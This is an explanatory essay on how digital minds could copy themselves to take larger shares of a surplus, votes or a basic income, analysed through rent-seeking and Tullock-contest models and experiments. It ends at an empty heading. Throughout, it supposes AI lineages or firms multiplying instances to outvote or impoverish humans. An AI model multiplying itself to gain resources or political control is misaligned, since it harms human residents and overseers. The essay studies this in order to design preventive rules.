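# Copying for a larger share: how digital minds could use up a surplus by multiplying, and which rules would prevent it

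## Why would a digital mind copy itself to get a larger share?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be a brain emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would, or an artificial intelligence not modelled on a particular brain. This section is about digital minds with interests of their own, for whom things can go well or badly. It assumes that such minds could exist, but whether any exist today is unsettled. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

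Anyone with a spare computer can duplicate software exactly, quickly and at little cost. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. A copy also needs no childhood, because it starts with everything the original knows.

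A digital mind can gain by copying itself when a surplus is divided by number of members. If two parties split a gain in proportion to their membership, a party that can make new members with few resources can enlarge its portion without contributing anything. The other party can do the same. Running the extra members uses resources, which reduces the gain the parties are competing for.

Suppose Ada is an emulated accountant. Each running copy of her is an *instance*, and Ada and all the copies descended from her form a *lineage*. Ada could earn 300 a year on her own, and Ben, an emulated engineer with his own lineage, could earn 500. A joint business would bring in 2,000. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail, which is 300 for Ada and 500 for Ben. The *surplus* is what agreement adds to that total, which is 2,000 minus 800, or 1,200. A *bargaining share* is the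 fraction of the surplus that one lineage receives. If Ada ends up with 700, she has received 400 of the surplus, so her bargaining share is one third.

Ada and Ben could split the 1,200 evenly between the two lineages, however many instances each contains, and then a second Ada would bring in nothing extra. The number of instances matters when a law or a principle of equal treatment gives every person the same amount, such as one vote or a flat payment from the state.

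### Rent seeking

Since the 1960s, economists have studied *rent seeking*, in which people spend resources to win a larger share of something that already exists instead of producing something new. A *rent* is income above the minimum needed to get someone to supply the work or resource that earns it. *Rent dissipation* occurs when the costs of competing for a rent use it up, and economists measure it as the total of those costs divided by the rent.

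For example, a town might give a street market 1,000 a year, split equally among its stalls. Ten traders keep one stall each and would trade there anyway, so the 100 that each receives is rent. If one trader sets up a second stall with nothing on it, each of the eleven stalls draws about 91, and he collects about 182 instead of 100. If the empty stall costs him 20 a year, he is about 62 better off. The other nine traders together lose about 82, the same amount he gained before paying for the stall. The market sells no more than before, so the 20 is wasted. Dissipation is therefore 20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent, and with 25 such stalls it would be 50 per cent.

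The economist Gordon Tullock arrived at the idea through a puzzle about monopoly. When economists began to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs in the 1950s, they kept finding almost none. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) reprints two estimates that put the harm from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. The usual method counted only the purchases that people didn't make because of high prices. It treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer, with no loss to society. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Tullock replied that people use up real resources trying to get the transfer. In his later example, a firm could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it spent $99 to drive out its rivals. The firm gains by spending the $99, but its books then show a profit of only $1, and anyone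 who looks only at the books will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters. Theft is similar, because the stolen money only changes hands, but the thief's time and the resources that go into the victim's locks are used up.

Few people read Tullock's paper when it came out, and the economist Anne Krueger, who gave "rent seeking" its name, seems not to have known of it. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes governments that capped imports and handed out licences for those they still allowed. Under one system, officials allotted licences for materials in proportion to each firm's capacity, which gave owners a reason to expand their factories even when they weren't using them fully. Under another, officials divided licences for consumer goods among wholesalers in proportion to their applications, and anyone could become a wholesaler. Too many firms entered,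 each too small to work efficiently, and each earned only an ordinary return.

The wholesalers' case closely resembles copying. Officials counted applicants, so more firms applied, and many half-used firms did work that fewer firms could have done with fewer resources. The rents were large. Krueger estimated rents of all kinds at 7.3 per cent of national income in India in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of gross national product in Turkey in 1968. As the economist David Henderson points out in an encyclopedia entry, these figures measure the size of the rents, not how much people spent to get them.

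The legal scholar Richard Posner filled that gap by assuming, in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), that firms compete freely to become the monopolist and keep spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar to the expected value of the monopoly. If the cost of competing is also constant, firms spend the whole rent competing for it. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, observe that Tullock and Krueger had also assumed this complete dissipation, and that it need not happen. Tullock himself came to doubt it, because he saw much less rent seeking than the size of the available rents suggested. The early literature therefore establishes why people compete for rents much more firmly than how much they spend doing so. Estimating how much of a surplus copying would use up requires a model of how many instances each lineage would make.

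### Copies that work and copies that only claim

Some copies produce more than they cost to run. If Ada has more clients than she can serve, a second instance that bills 5 and costs 1 to run adds 4 to the world's output, and nobody has to lose by it. Shulman and Bostrom expect market forces to cause a good deal of this copying, possibly until wages fall to the cost of making one more mind. By contrast, a copy made only to enlarge a claim earns nothing by its work and exists because it is counted under the rule for dividing the surplus.

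One can tell the two apart by asking whether the copy would still pay for itself if the rule ignored it. Its work may cover only part of its cost. Suppose an instance costs 1 to run, does work worth 0.7 and brings its lineage an extra 0.5 from the surplus. The lineage gains 0.2 by making it, but everyone taken together loses 0.3, because the 0.5 comes out of other shares. Nobody would have made this copy without the claim, yet an inspector would find it doing useful work.

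Real copying would probably often be mixed in this way. Krueger noticed the same mixture among importers. Firms seldom specialise in rent seeking, which is usually one part of an ordinary production or distribution business, and most people who do it do not think of themselves as rent seekers. A factory wing built to qualify for licences looks much like one built to fill orders. Similarly, an outsider who knew only the number of instances could tell little about why each one was running.

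The trader keeps the takings from the empty table, but Ada's copy is a mind with interests of its own. If every instance receives an equal portion, the copy's portion belongs to the copy. Ada should therefore not pay to create a copy if she cares only about the income of the instance she happens to be, because each new instance makes her own portion smaller.

But she may well care about more than that. She may regard the copy as herself; Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Or she may have goals that do not refer to her. If Ada wants a certain forest preserved, so does her copy, and it doesn't matter which of them holds the money. Philosophers call such goals non-indexical, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that an AI with such goals can be copied to produce a population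 of agents with the same motives. They also suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights jointly, for example in intellectual property, and a lineage that pooled its money would have the same motive as the trader. The decision may also lie with someone else, such as a firm that makes the copies and takes a share of what they receive.

The motive to copy therefore belongs to the lineage, or to whoever controls it, and an instance shares it only under one of these conditions. Even if not every digital mind wants to multiply, this motive may be enough to cause a problem. If the rule divides the surplus per head, a single lineage that copies itself leaves less for everyone else, including the lineages that hold back. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution favours "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run".

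### Basic income and votes

Shulman and Bostrom describe two situations in which an existing institution would give each person an equal share, so digital minds could gain a larger total share by copying themselves. One is a universal basic income, a regular payment to every member of society, which people often propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose that digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do. A state with a budget of 10 billion and a million residents can pay each of them 10,000 a year. If 99 million digital minds are added, the payment falls to 100, which is too little for any human to live on. But if a digital mind costs 50 a year to run, each new copy still receives more than it costs, so the copying continues and the payment keeps falling towards 50.

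Shulman and Bostrom think humans would still lose out if money were paid according to benefit instead of equally. It would go to whoever could benefit most from it, and a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. The argument does not depend on anything specific to computers. They imagine people who can turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. If even a few of these people kept having children they couldn't support, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system.

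*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits only to disabled people, and few regard this as discrimination against everyone else. If humans need more to survive, the state may pay them more. This is a good reply to the claim that fairness forces the human payment down to 100, but it does less to protect the budget. If the state in the example pays each human 9,000, it has 1 billion left, which supports 20 million digital minds at 50 each. If another million instances are then created, they have the same need, and the state must cut somebody's payment, raise more money or decline to count the new instances.

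The other situation is an election. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would change their constitutions so that victory did not go to whoever was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". The temptation to copy is stronger with votes than with stipends. A lineage with 49 per cent of the stipends gets 49 per cent of the money, but going from 49 to 51 per cent of the votes may take it from having nothing to controlling the whole government, including its power over transfer payments and property law. Someone other than a digital mind could also benefit. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, raise the possibility that a single company could create very large numbers of digital "persons" with the right to vote.

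Bostrom and Shulman later condensed both situations into tentative propositions. The first is that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. The second is that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run for digital minds, but only in the very long run for humans. This is mostly because human populations grow slowly enough for a welfare state to adjust its taxes and payments as it goes, while a population of software might grow too fast for that.

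Companies currently decide how many instances of a model run, and no instance has a legal claim to a share of anything. US law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights of their own, as Alexander and Caviola explain, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that Delaware, by contrast, is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself.

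### The division before any copying

Return to Ada and Ben, and set aside the 300 and 500 that they could earn without each other. Write V for the surplus, so V = 1,200, and c for the cost of making and running one instance, so c = 1. There are m = 2 lineages. Let k stand for the number of instances in one lineage and K for the number in all lineages together. If every instance receives an equal part of the surplus, a lineage with k instances receives the fraction k/K of it and pays c for each instance, the original included, which leaves the lineage with

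V × k/K − c × k.

Before any copying, each lineage has one instance, so k = 1 and K = 2. Each lineage receives 1,200 × 1/2 = 600, pays a running cost of 1 and keeps 599.

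## How far does the copying go, and how much of the surplus does it consume?

If Ada and Ben run one instance each, they both keep 599. If Ada runs a second instance, she holds two of the three claims, receives 800, pays 2 and keeps 798, while Ben drops to 399. A third instance takes her to 897. Each further copy adds less, because less of Ben's portion is left to take. Ada should stop when the next copy would bring in less than the 1 it costs. If Ben stays at one instance, she stops at 34.

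Ben can then do the same. If the two take turns, and each picks the number that is best against the other's current number, the race runs like this:

| Move | Ada's instances | Ben's instances | Ada keeps | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 599 | 599 |
| Ada copies | 34 | 1 | 1,132 | 33 |
| Ben copies | 34 | 168 | 168 | 830 |
| Ada copies | 281 | 168 | 470 | 281 |
| Ben copies | 281 | 300 | 299 | 320 |
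| Ada copies | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

At 300 instances each, neither lineage can gain by adding or removing instances while the other's number stays the same, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Each lineage receives 600, the same as before the copying began, but now pays 300 for it instead of 1. Together they spend 600 of the 1,200, including the 2 that the originals would have cost anyway, so dissipation is 50 per cent. Both would prefer to go back to one instance each, but if Ben did so alone, Ada would do best with 34 instances.

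### The general formula

Take a lineage with k instances out of K in all. One more instance brings in a new portion of about V/K. It also makes every portion slightly smaller, by about V/K², and the lineage already holds k of those portions. The net gain from the new instance is therefore

V/K − V × k/K² = V × (K − k)/K².

The lineage goes on copying until this equals c. If there are m identical lineages, each has k = K/m, and the condition becomes V × (m − 1)/(m × K) = c. Rearranging gives the total number of instances:

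K = V × (m − 1)/(m × c).

Multiplying by c gives the total cost, V × (m − 1)/m, so the lineages use up the fraction (m − 1)/m of the surplus. Each lineage receives V/m and keeps V/m² after paying for its copies.

Tullock published this model in 1980, with money spent on lobbying in place of copies, and economists call it a Tullock contest. His version raises each contestant's effort to some power before working out the shares. A plain head count is the case where the power is 1. The contestants may compete for the whole prize, with effort setting the odds, or for a share of it. Cornes and Hartley (2002) note in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that the same payoff formula covers both cases, as long as the contestants are indifferent to risk.

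With V = 1,200 and c = 1, the results are:

| Lineages (m) | Instances in each | Total spent | Each lineage keeps | Surplus used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| 4 | 225 | 900 | 75 | 75% |
| 10 | 108 | 1,080 | 12 | 90% |
| 20 | 57 | 1,140 | 3 | 95% |

A lineage with more rivals makes fewer copies, but the total number of copies still rises. Each new copy takes from everyone's portion, and the smaller a lineage's holding, the less of that loss it bears.

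Cheaper computing leads to more copies but no savings, at least when costs fall for every lineage alike. If the cost per instance, c, falls by half, to 0.5, two lineages run 600 instances each instead of 300 and still spend 600 in all. The fraction of the surplus consumed, (m − 1)/m, does not depend on c, because the lineages are competing for a fixed sum and that sum determines how much they are willing to spend.

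### When every instance decides for itself

So far each lineage has acted as one decision-maker. At the two-lineage resting point, with 600 instances running, each instance receives 2 and costs 1. A new copy of Ada would therefore collect about 2, but about 1 of that would come from her other 300 instances. The rest would only just cover the copy's cost, so Ada's lineage doesn't make it.

A copy that cared only about its own account would ignore the loss to its siblings. It would see a portion of 2 on offer for a cost of 1 and make a further copy, if it could share in the proceeds. So would a firm that had no instances yet and could keep what new ones received. The copying then stops only when a portion has fallen to the cost of an instance, V/K = c, which gives

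K = V/c.

In the example that is 1,200 instances, each receiving 1 and costing 1, with nothing left of the surplus.

The economist H. Scott Gordon described the same outcome in 1954 for a fishery open to anyone. A single owner of the fishing ground would send out another boat only if it added more to the value of the total catch than it cost to run. Independent skippers look at what the average boat earns, and they keep arriving as long as that exceeds their costs, even though part of each newcomer's catch would have gone to the boats already there. They stop when no one makes a profit from the fishing ground. The copying model is harsher because an extra claimant adds nothing to the surplus, while an extra boat may increase the total catch.

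Posner's assumption of complete dissipation is thus correct for copiers who act individually, but two well-organised lineages would waste half as much. The amount wasted therefore depends heavily on whether the instances of a lineage keep acting together. If Ada's copies develop different aims and begin to keep separate accounts, one lineage has in effect become many, so m can rise without anyone founding a new lineage.

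### When only one side can copy

Humans cannot duplicate themselves, so in a mixed society the race may have only one runner. Suppose the rule counts h human heads, which stay fixed, and a single lineage of digital minds. The lineage's gain from one more instance is V × h/K², because the humans hold all the claims that are not its own. Setting this equal to c gives K = √(V × h/c), and the lineage chooses

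k = √(V × h/c) − h.

With three humans, V × h is 3,600. Its square root, 60, is the total number of claims, so the lineage runs 57 instances. Before the copying, the humans held three of the four claims and received 900, or 75 per cent of the surplus. Now they hold three of the 60 and receive 60 between them, or 5 per cent. The lineage's income rises from 300 to 1,140. Running its instances costs 57, which is under 5 per cent of the surplus.

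Nearly all of the surplus survives in this case, but nearly all of it goes to the lineage. The lineage can stop copying early because no rival is copying against it. One-sided copying can never use up more than a quarter of the surplus. In the example, it uses up a full quarter only when there are 300 humans, in which case the lineage runs 300 instances and takes half of the surplus. With 1,200 humans, the lineage makes no copies, because a portion is already worth no more than an instance costs.

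Cheaper computing also has a different effect here, because the humans' share, √(h × c/V), shrinks as copies get cheaper. If c falls to a quarter of its old level, the lineage runs 117 instances, the three humans' share falls to 2.5 per cent, and the amount wasted on copies falls to about 2.4 per cent of the surplus.

In the basic-income example from the previous section, the payment falls to 50, the yearly cost of running a digital mind, if every instance, or every firm that can make one, decides independently whether to make more. A single lineage maximising its total income after running costs would stop at about 13 million instances, with the payment down from 10,000 to about 707. This would still be a disaster for the residents, but only about 7 per cent of the budget would go on running the copies.

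If a second lineage joins the three humans and the first lineage, both effects appear. The two lineages run about 300 instances each, the same as they would without the humans. They spend about half the surplus competing with each other, and the three humans receive about 6 between them. A lone copier can also leave people outvoted or impoverished, but the destruction of the surplus comes from rivalry between copiers.

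### Unequal costs, diminishing returns and the price of entry

Real lineages would hardly be identical. One might own better hardware, or be a smaller program that runs on less of it. Cornes and Hartley give a formula for two contestants who get different results from the same spending. If a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of claims that each can buy with one unit of money, the fraction of the rent they use up is

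2 × a₁ × a₂/(a₁ + a₂)².

Ada and Ben use up half the surplus when their copying costs are equal and less otherwise. Suppose Ada still pays 1 for an instance and Ben pays a third of that. Each spends 225, which buys Ada 225 instances and Ben 675. Ada receives 300 and keeps 75, while Ben receives 900 and keeps 675. Together they use up 37.5 per cent of the surplus. If Ben's copies cost a tenth of Ada's, the figure drops to about 17 per cent, because Ada can see that she has little hope of matching Ben's number of copies, and Ben has little need to spend heavily.

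Extra competitors do not necessarily undo this. In another of Cornes and Hartley's examples, one efficient contestant faces a large crowd of less efficient ones. If the crowd pays ten times as much per claim, total spending settles at 19 per cent of the rent, however many join. But the result requires that only one contestant be efficient. Once many have the better technology, those without it drop out, the rest have equal costs, and dissipation climbs towards 100 per cent. The surplus would be safe only if one competitor could keep its lead in the cost of running software, and others can often buy or imitate cheap computing.

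Dissipation is also lower when money buys copies at a diminishing rate, for instance because a lineage uses its cheapest electricity and chips first. Let r measure the diminishing returns, so that spending x buys claims in proportion to x raised to the power r, where r is no greater than 1. Cornes and Hartley show that identical contestants then use up

r × (1 − 1/m)

of the rent. With r = 1/2, two lineages would use up a quarter of the surplus instead of half, and no number of lineages would use up more than half. This is less reassuring than it looks. When there are very many lineages, each spends only a little, so the cost of a lineage's first few copies is what counts. If those come at a steady price and only later ones get dearer, dissipation still approaches the whole surplus as m grows.

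Some of the surplus can also be lost through the entry of new lineages. If there are only two lineages, or four, something must be keeping others out, most likely the cost of starting one, such as scanning a brain or training a new AI. Cornes and Hartley add this entry fee to the model. Newcomers enter one at a time as long as their expected winnings cover the fee, and then all the lineages compete as before.

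The four lineages that spent 900 on copies kept 75 each before the entry fee. With a fifth lineage, each would have kept 48. If exactly four entered, the fee must have been more than 48 and no more than 75. Four such fees come to between 192 and 300, which brings total spending to at least 1,092 of the 1,200. Dissipation is therefore at least 91 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if only the copies are counted. With r = 1/2, including the fees raises dissipation even more, from 37.5 to at least 85.5 per cent. In an extreme case, the fee is 299, only two lineages enter, and together they use up 1,198 of the 1,200.

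As the fee shrinks towards zero, more lineages enter and the total loss approaches the whole surplus, whatever the returns to copying. A small number of competitors is therefore weak evidence that little is being wasted. This argument counts the fee as a loss because contestants pay it only to compete, which may not be true of digital minds. A company that trains a new AI to do useful work would have borne most of that cost anyway, so competing for a share of the surplus would add almost nothing to it.

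### Can the copying cost more than the surplus is worth?

If the lineages foresee each other's behaviour, their total spending cannot exceed V on average, because any lineage that expected to lose money would decline to compete.

This point took some time to settle, because Tullock's own formula seemed to allow the opposite. Suppose two contestants compete for 1,200 and their chances depend on spending raised to the power 3, so a modest lead in spending gives a large lead in the odds. An election can work this way, since a few extra votes may decide it. The usual calculation tells each contestant to spend 900, for a total of 1,800, or 150 per cent of the prize. But each would then be spending 900 on an even chance of 1,200, which is worth only 600, and would do better not to compete. If one drops out, the other can win with almost no spending, and then the first would do better to re-enter.

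No fixed pair of amounts is stable. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) show that the contestants instead choose their spending at random, with odds that prevent either from exploiting the other. The total may exceed the prize on a given occasion if both spend a lot, but the average over many occasions never does, whatever the power in the formula.

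They checked their answer against a 1989 experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for 8 dollars. With the power set at 3, the pairs used up 84 per cent of the prize on average, far below the supposed 150 per cent and within the limit that Baye and colleagues had proved.

Contestants who underestimate the number of rivals can still overspend. Suppose six lineages enter, each believing it has only one rival. Each runs 300 instances, so the total cost is 1,800, and each lineage receives 200 after spending 300. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, recall the economist Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, in which people invested too much because no prospector could know how many others would stake claims. A disappointed prospector could go home, but a lineage that has made too many copies can cut its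 costs only by shutting some of them down, and by assumption these are minds with interests of their own.

### Contests in the laboratory

People in laboratory experiments spend more than the model predicts, often far more. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) varied the number of competitors and held everything else constant. In each of ten rounds, every participant received 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them to compete for a prize of 1,000 tokens. A person's chance of winning was their share of the group's total spending. The computer reshuffled the groups after each round, and at the end the experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen round, at a dollar per 100 tokens.

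| Group size | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | about 2,930 |

The participants should have cut back sharply in the larger groups, but on average they hardly did. Groups of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth, even though the most profitable choice for any one member, given how the others were behaving, was to spend nothing. Practice did not help much either. When people changed their spending from one round to the next, they moved in the profitable direction 65 per cent of the time in pairs and 49 per cent of the time in groups of nine.

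Sheremeta (2013) collected 30 studies of this kind in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found that spending was significantly above the prediction in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 per cent. In some of the studies, the average participant lost money.

Still, the model is better at predicting the direction of changes than their size. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that total spending generally rises with the number of contestants and the size of the prize, as the theory predicts. Weaker contestants also spend less against stronger ones, and total spending falls as the contest becomes more unequal. These findings support the claims that waste increases with the number of lineages and decreases when they are unequal, but they don't show that figures such as 75 or 90 per cent are exact.

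Most of these experiments used a lottery with one winner, whereas a head count divides the surplus with certainty. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012) compared a lottery with a prize shared in proportion to effort. Theory predicts the same effort in both, but people put in less when they shared the prize, though still more than predicted. According to Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, effort under proportional sharing was about 30 per cent above the prediction in the published version of that experiment, which has the same title (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020). This is probably the fairest laboratory figure to compare with the copying model. If Ada and Ben overshot by as much, they would run 390 instances each and use up 65 per cent of the surplus instead of 50.

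#### Why people overspend

Whether digital minds would overspend depends on why people do, which is partly by mistake. A confused participant who picks a number at random will tend to overspend if the range of permitted numbers is wide. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, four people competed for a prize of 120, and each was predicted to spend 22.5. Participants who could spend up to 60 averaged 29.3, while those who could spend only up to 40 averaged 21.0. The two studies in the survey that found no significant overspending both had caps well below the value of the prize. Sheremeta warns that people with a higher cap had also been given more money, and may have spent more because they felt richer.

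Some people also like to win. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta asked the participants to compete once more, for a prize worth nothing. More than 40 per cent paid to take part, and they tended to be the ones who had spent more when the prize was real. In *Strategic thinking in contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2021) had participants send suggested bids and messages to a partner, and the researchers then read the messages. The best predictors of overspending were how much people expected others to bid and how much their messages dwelt on winning.

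Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalyzed the same 30 studies in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found that each additional contestant was associated with overspending about 21 percentage points higher. People who played only once overspent by about 45 points more than those who played repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that experience helps somewhat. The data are limited. All the experiments took place in five Western countries, and the analysis could not give larger studies more weight because sample sizes and margins of error were not available.

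A brain emulation would presumably keep the human taste for winning and the tendency to miscalculate, but an AI might have neither. Nobody seems to have checked this for the relevant kind of contest. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies comparing language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests.

The nearest evidence comes from auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, several of them from a generation since replaced. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. People tend to bid more than that. Most of the models that strayed from this policy bid too little, and a model built to reason at length before answering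 came close to the theoretical bid in auctions where each bidder knew its own valuation. Teo mentions a similar result for bargaining, in which models with stronger reasoning moved closer to the theory and further from human behaviour. The bare formula, without the human excess, may therefore be the better guide to how far capable AI systems would copy. This is a guess from similar cases, and it offers limited comfort, because even the bare formula has ten lineages using up 90 per cent of the surplus.

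### Tullock's puzzle

Outside the laboratory, by contrast, Tullock saw less rent seeking than the size of the rents suggested. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, trace his unease about this to at least 1972.

Some of the waste may be hard to see. Politicians who create rents and profit from them have little reason to publish figures, so researchers have had to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a capital city, or of expensive restaurants and golf courses where lobbyists might meet officials. Anyone who added up only the lobbying bills would also miss the entry costs in Cornes and Hartley's model. But Tullock thought the shortfall was real and offered two main reasons for it.

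His favourite explanation was that voters punish open handouts. In his example, a city government wants to benefit its bus drivers. It could raise their pay, but taxpayers would notice, so it subsidises routes that hardly anyone uses, which increases the demand for drivers. The drivers gain less than they would from a raise, because much of the money goes on running nearly empty buses, and a smaller gain attracts less competition. Rent seeking is therefore low, but there is still waste because the public pays for the buses. Hillman and Ursprung accept the explanation and add that it applies more to democracies than to autocracies.

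A head-count rule entitles every instance to a portion, so a lineage that multiplies could claim the extra portions openly, without a disguise of this kind. Voters might be outraged and demand a different rule, but their disapproval would not make copying less profitable while the existing rule stood.

Tullock's other reason was free-riding. A tariff helps every firm in an industry, whether or not it paid for the lobbying, so each firm is inclined to let the others pay. This reason also applies poorly to copying, because a new instance brings its portion only to its own lineage. Instances that share goals and money, as the previous section supposed some would, also have less reason than members of a human trade association to leave the work to one another.

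Later economists have added to the list. Dickson and colleagues mention risk aversion, differences in how much contestants value the prize, and uncertainty about the number of rivals. Risk aversion discourages people from spending money on a chance of winning, but a lineage that receives a known fraction of a known sum takes no such chance. The other two could well apply. A lineage with little use for the money, or with expensive copies, would compete less, and its rivals could then compete less too.

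Dickson and colleagues' own explanation is that people care less about each extra unit of a prize as the prize gets bigger. In their model, the fraction used up is (m − 1)/m multiplied by the value a contestant puts on one more unit of the prize, relative to a unit of effort. Suppose Ada and Ben are so comfortable with 600 each that another unit is worth only a tenth as much to them as a unit of effort. They would then use up 5 per cent of the surplus instead of 50. With a small prize, where each unit matters much more, the same formula can give more than 100 per cent. The assumption therefore explains both why people lobby modestly for large favours and why they overspend to win a few dollars in the laboratory. Even when contestants overspend, if Dickson and colleagues measure the loss in the contestants' own satisfaction rather than in money, it never exceeds what there was to gain.

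The explanation works when winning one kind of thing means giving up another. A lobbyist who is already rich, for example, may prefer a free evening to more money. But copies run on computing, which a lineage can buy with the surplus it receives. If a copy costs 1 and brings in 1.10, the lineage ends up 0.10 richer, so it would keep copying to the same point as before, however little it values the extra money. Diminishing value would restrain it only if copying used up something it could not buy, such as the original Ada's attention, or if it disliked creating copies for this purpose.

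## What if more copies also bring more power?

If an extra instance is valuable only because a rule counts heads, repealing the rule removes that value. But numbers can also matter without such a rule. If talks break down and the parties fight, a lineage with a thousand instances is probably harder to beat than one with ten. The extra instances therefore improve the lineage's disagreement point, which is the outcome it can expect if talks fail. Both sides know this during the talks, so the larger lineage can hold out for more.

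### Two clans and one crop

*Easter Island's Collapse* (De la Croix and Dottori, 2007) models two clans that share an island without secure property rights. Each clan first chooses how many children its members will have, taking the other clan's choice as given. Once the children grow up, the clans bargain over the crop. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner takes whatever the fighting has not ruined.

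Under an agreement, clan 1 receives this share of the crop:

θ = γω + (1 − ω) × N₁^μ/(N₁^μ + N₂^μ).

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of adults in the two clans. The fraction at the end is clan 1's chance of winning a war. It is Tullock's formula with fighters in place of spending. The exponent μ measures how decisive numbers are. A clan with 60 per cent of the fighters wins 60 per cent of the time if μ is 1, and about 69 per cent of the time if μ is 2. A war would ruin a fraction ω of the crop. Avoiding the war saves that fraction, and clan 1 gets a share γ of the saving. This share reflects advantages other than numbers, such as better land.

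Suppose the crop is 1,200 baskets, clan 1 has 60 adults and clan 2 has 40. Suppose also that a war would ruin a fifth of the crop, μ is 1 and γ is one half. A war would leave 960 baskets, of which clan 1 would get 576 on average and clan 2 would get 384. Agreement saves the other 240, which the clans split evenly. Clan 1 ends up with 696 baskets and clan 2 with 504, so θ is 0.58. The threat of war settles who gets 960 of the baskets, even though no war takes place. Only the other 240 are a surplus in the sense of a gain from agreeing.

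The formula carries over to Ada and Ben. Suppose that 1,200 a year already exists and that they would fight for it if they could not agree. If each runs k instances, one more raises its owner's chance of winning by about μ/(4k), which is worth (1 − ω) × 1,200 × μ/(4k). Each lineage goes on copying until this equals c, so each runs

k = μ × (1 − ω) × 1,200/(4c).

With c = 1, the results are:

| Fraction a fight would destroy (ω) | Decisiveness of numbers (μ) | Instances in each lineage | Fraction of the 1,200 spent on copies |
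|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 225 | 37.5% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 150 | 25% |
| 0 | 2 | 600 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 300 | 50% |

The top row is the same as under the head-count rule. If strength in a fight is proportional to numbers and fighting destroys nothing, the threat of force alone leads to as much copying as a law that gives every instance an equal portion. Copying falls when fights destroy more, because numbers then affect a smaller part of the total, and rises when a numerical advantage is more decisive.

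De la Croix and Dottori prove that births on the island respond in the same directions, at least near the simplest version of their model. Births also fall when rearing children becomes more burdensome, which they represent by a parameter λ. A higher c reduces the number of instances, though not the total spent on them. But fewer births do help on the island, because the people themselves cause the damage by using up the forest and the soil.

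### Answering growth with growth

In the simplest version of the clan model, a war ruins nothing, μ is 1, child rearing is free, and the size of the harvest doesn't depend on the number of workers. If each adult in clan 2 has n₂ children, the best number for each adult in clan 1 is

n₁ = √(N₂ × n₂/N₁).

So if clan 2 has four times as many children as before, clan 1 should have twice as many. Parents in the model live on what their grown children give them. An extra child adds to this support but also lowers the crop per head. When the other clan is large, an extra child lowers the crop per head by a smaller proportion, and most of the loss falls on the other clan. Having children therefore becomes more attractive as the other clan grows.

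Mutual responses of this kind need not lead to runaway growth. If the clans start with 90 and 100 adults, the smaller one has 1.04 children per adult and the larger one 0.97. Their sizes converge to about 95 each, and the total population stays roughly the same. But when de la Croix and Dottori set μ to 1.3 and ω to 0.1, the figures become 1.47 and 1.36, and the island's population grows by about 40 per cent in one generation.

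In their long-run simulations, if μ is high compared with ω, the population outgrows the island's resources and both disappear. If ω is high compared with μ, people have too few children to replace themselves. Society is stable between these extremes. Overpopulation is more likely when raising children takes fewer resources or land is more productive.

Lineages that pay for every instance would not always respond to a rival's growth by growing too. If Ada runs 300 instances, Ben does best to run 300 of his own, but against 675 he does best to run only 225, and against 1,200 he does best to run none. A large enough lead therefore discourages the other side from copying, whereas it never does in the simplest clan model, where children cost their parents nothing directly.

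### Easter Island and Tikopia

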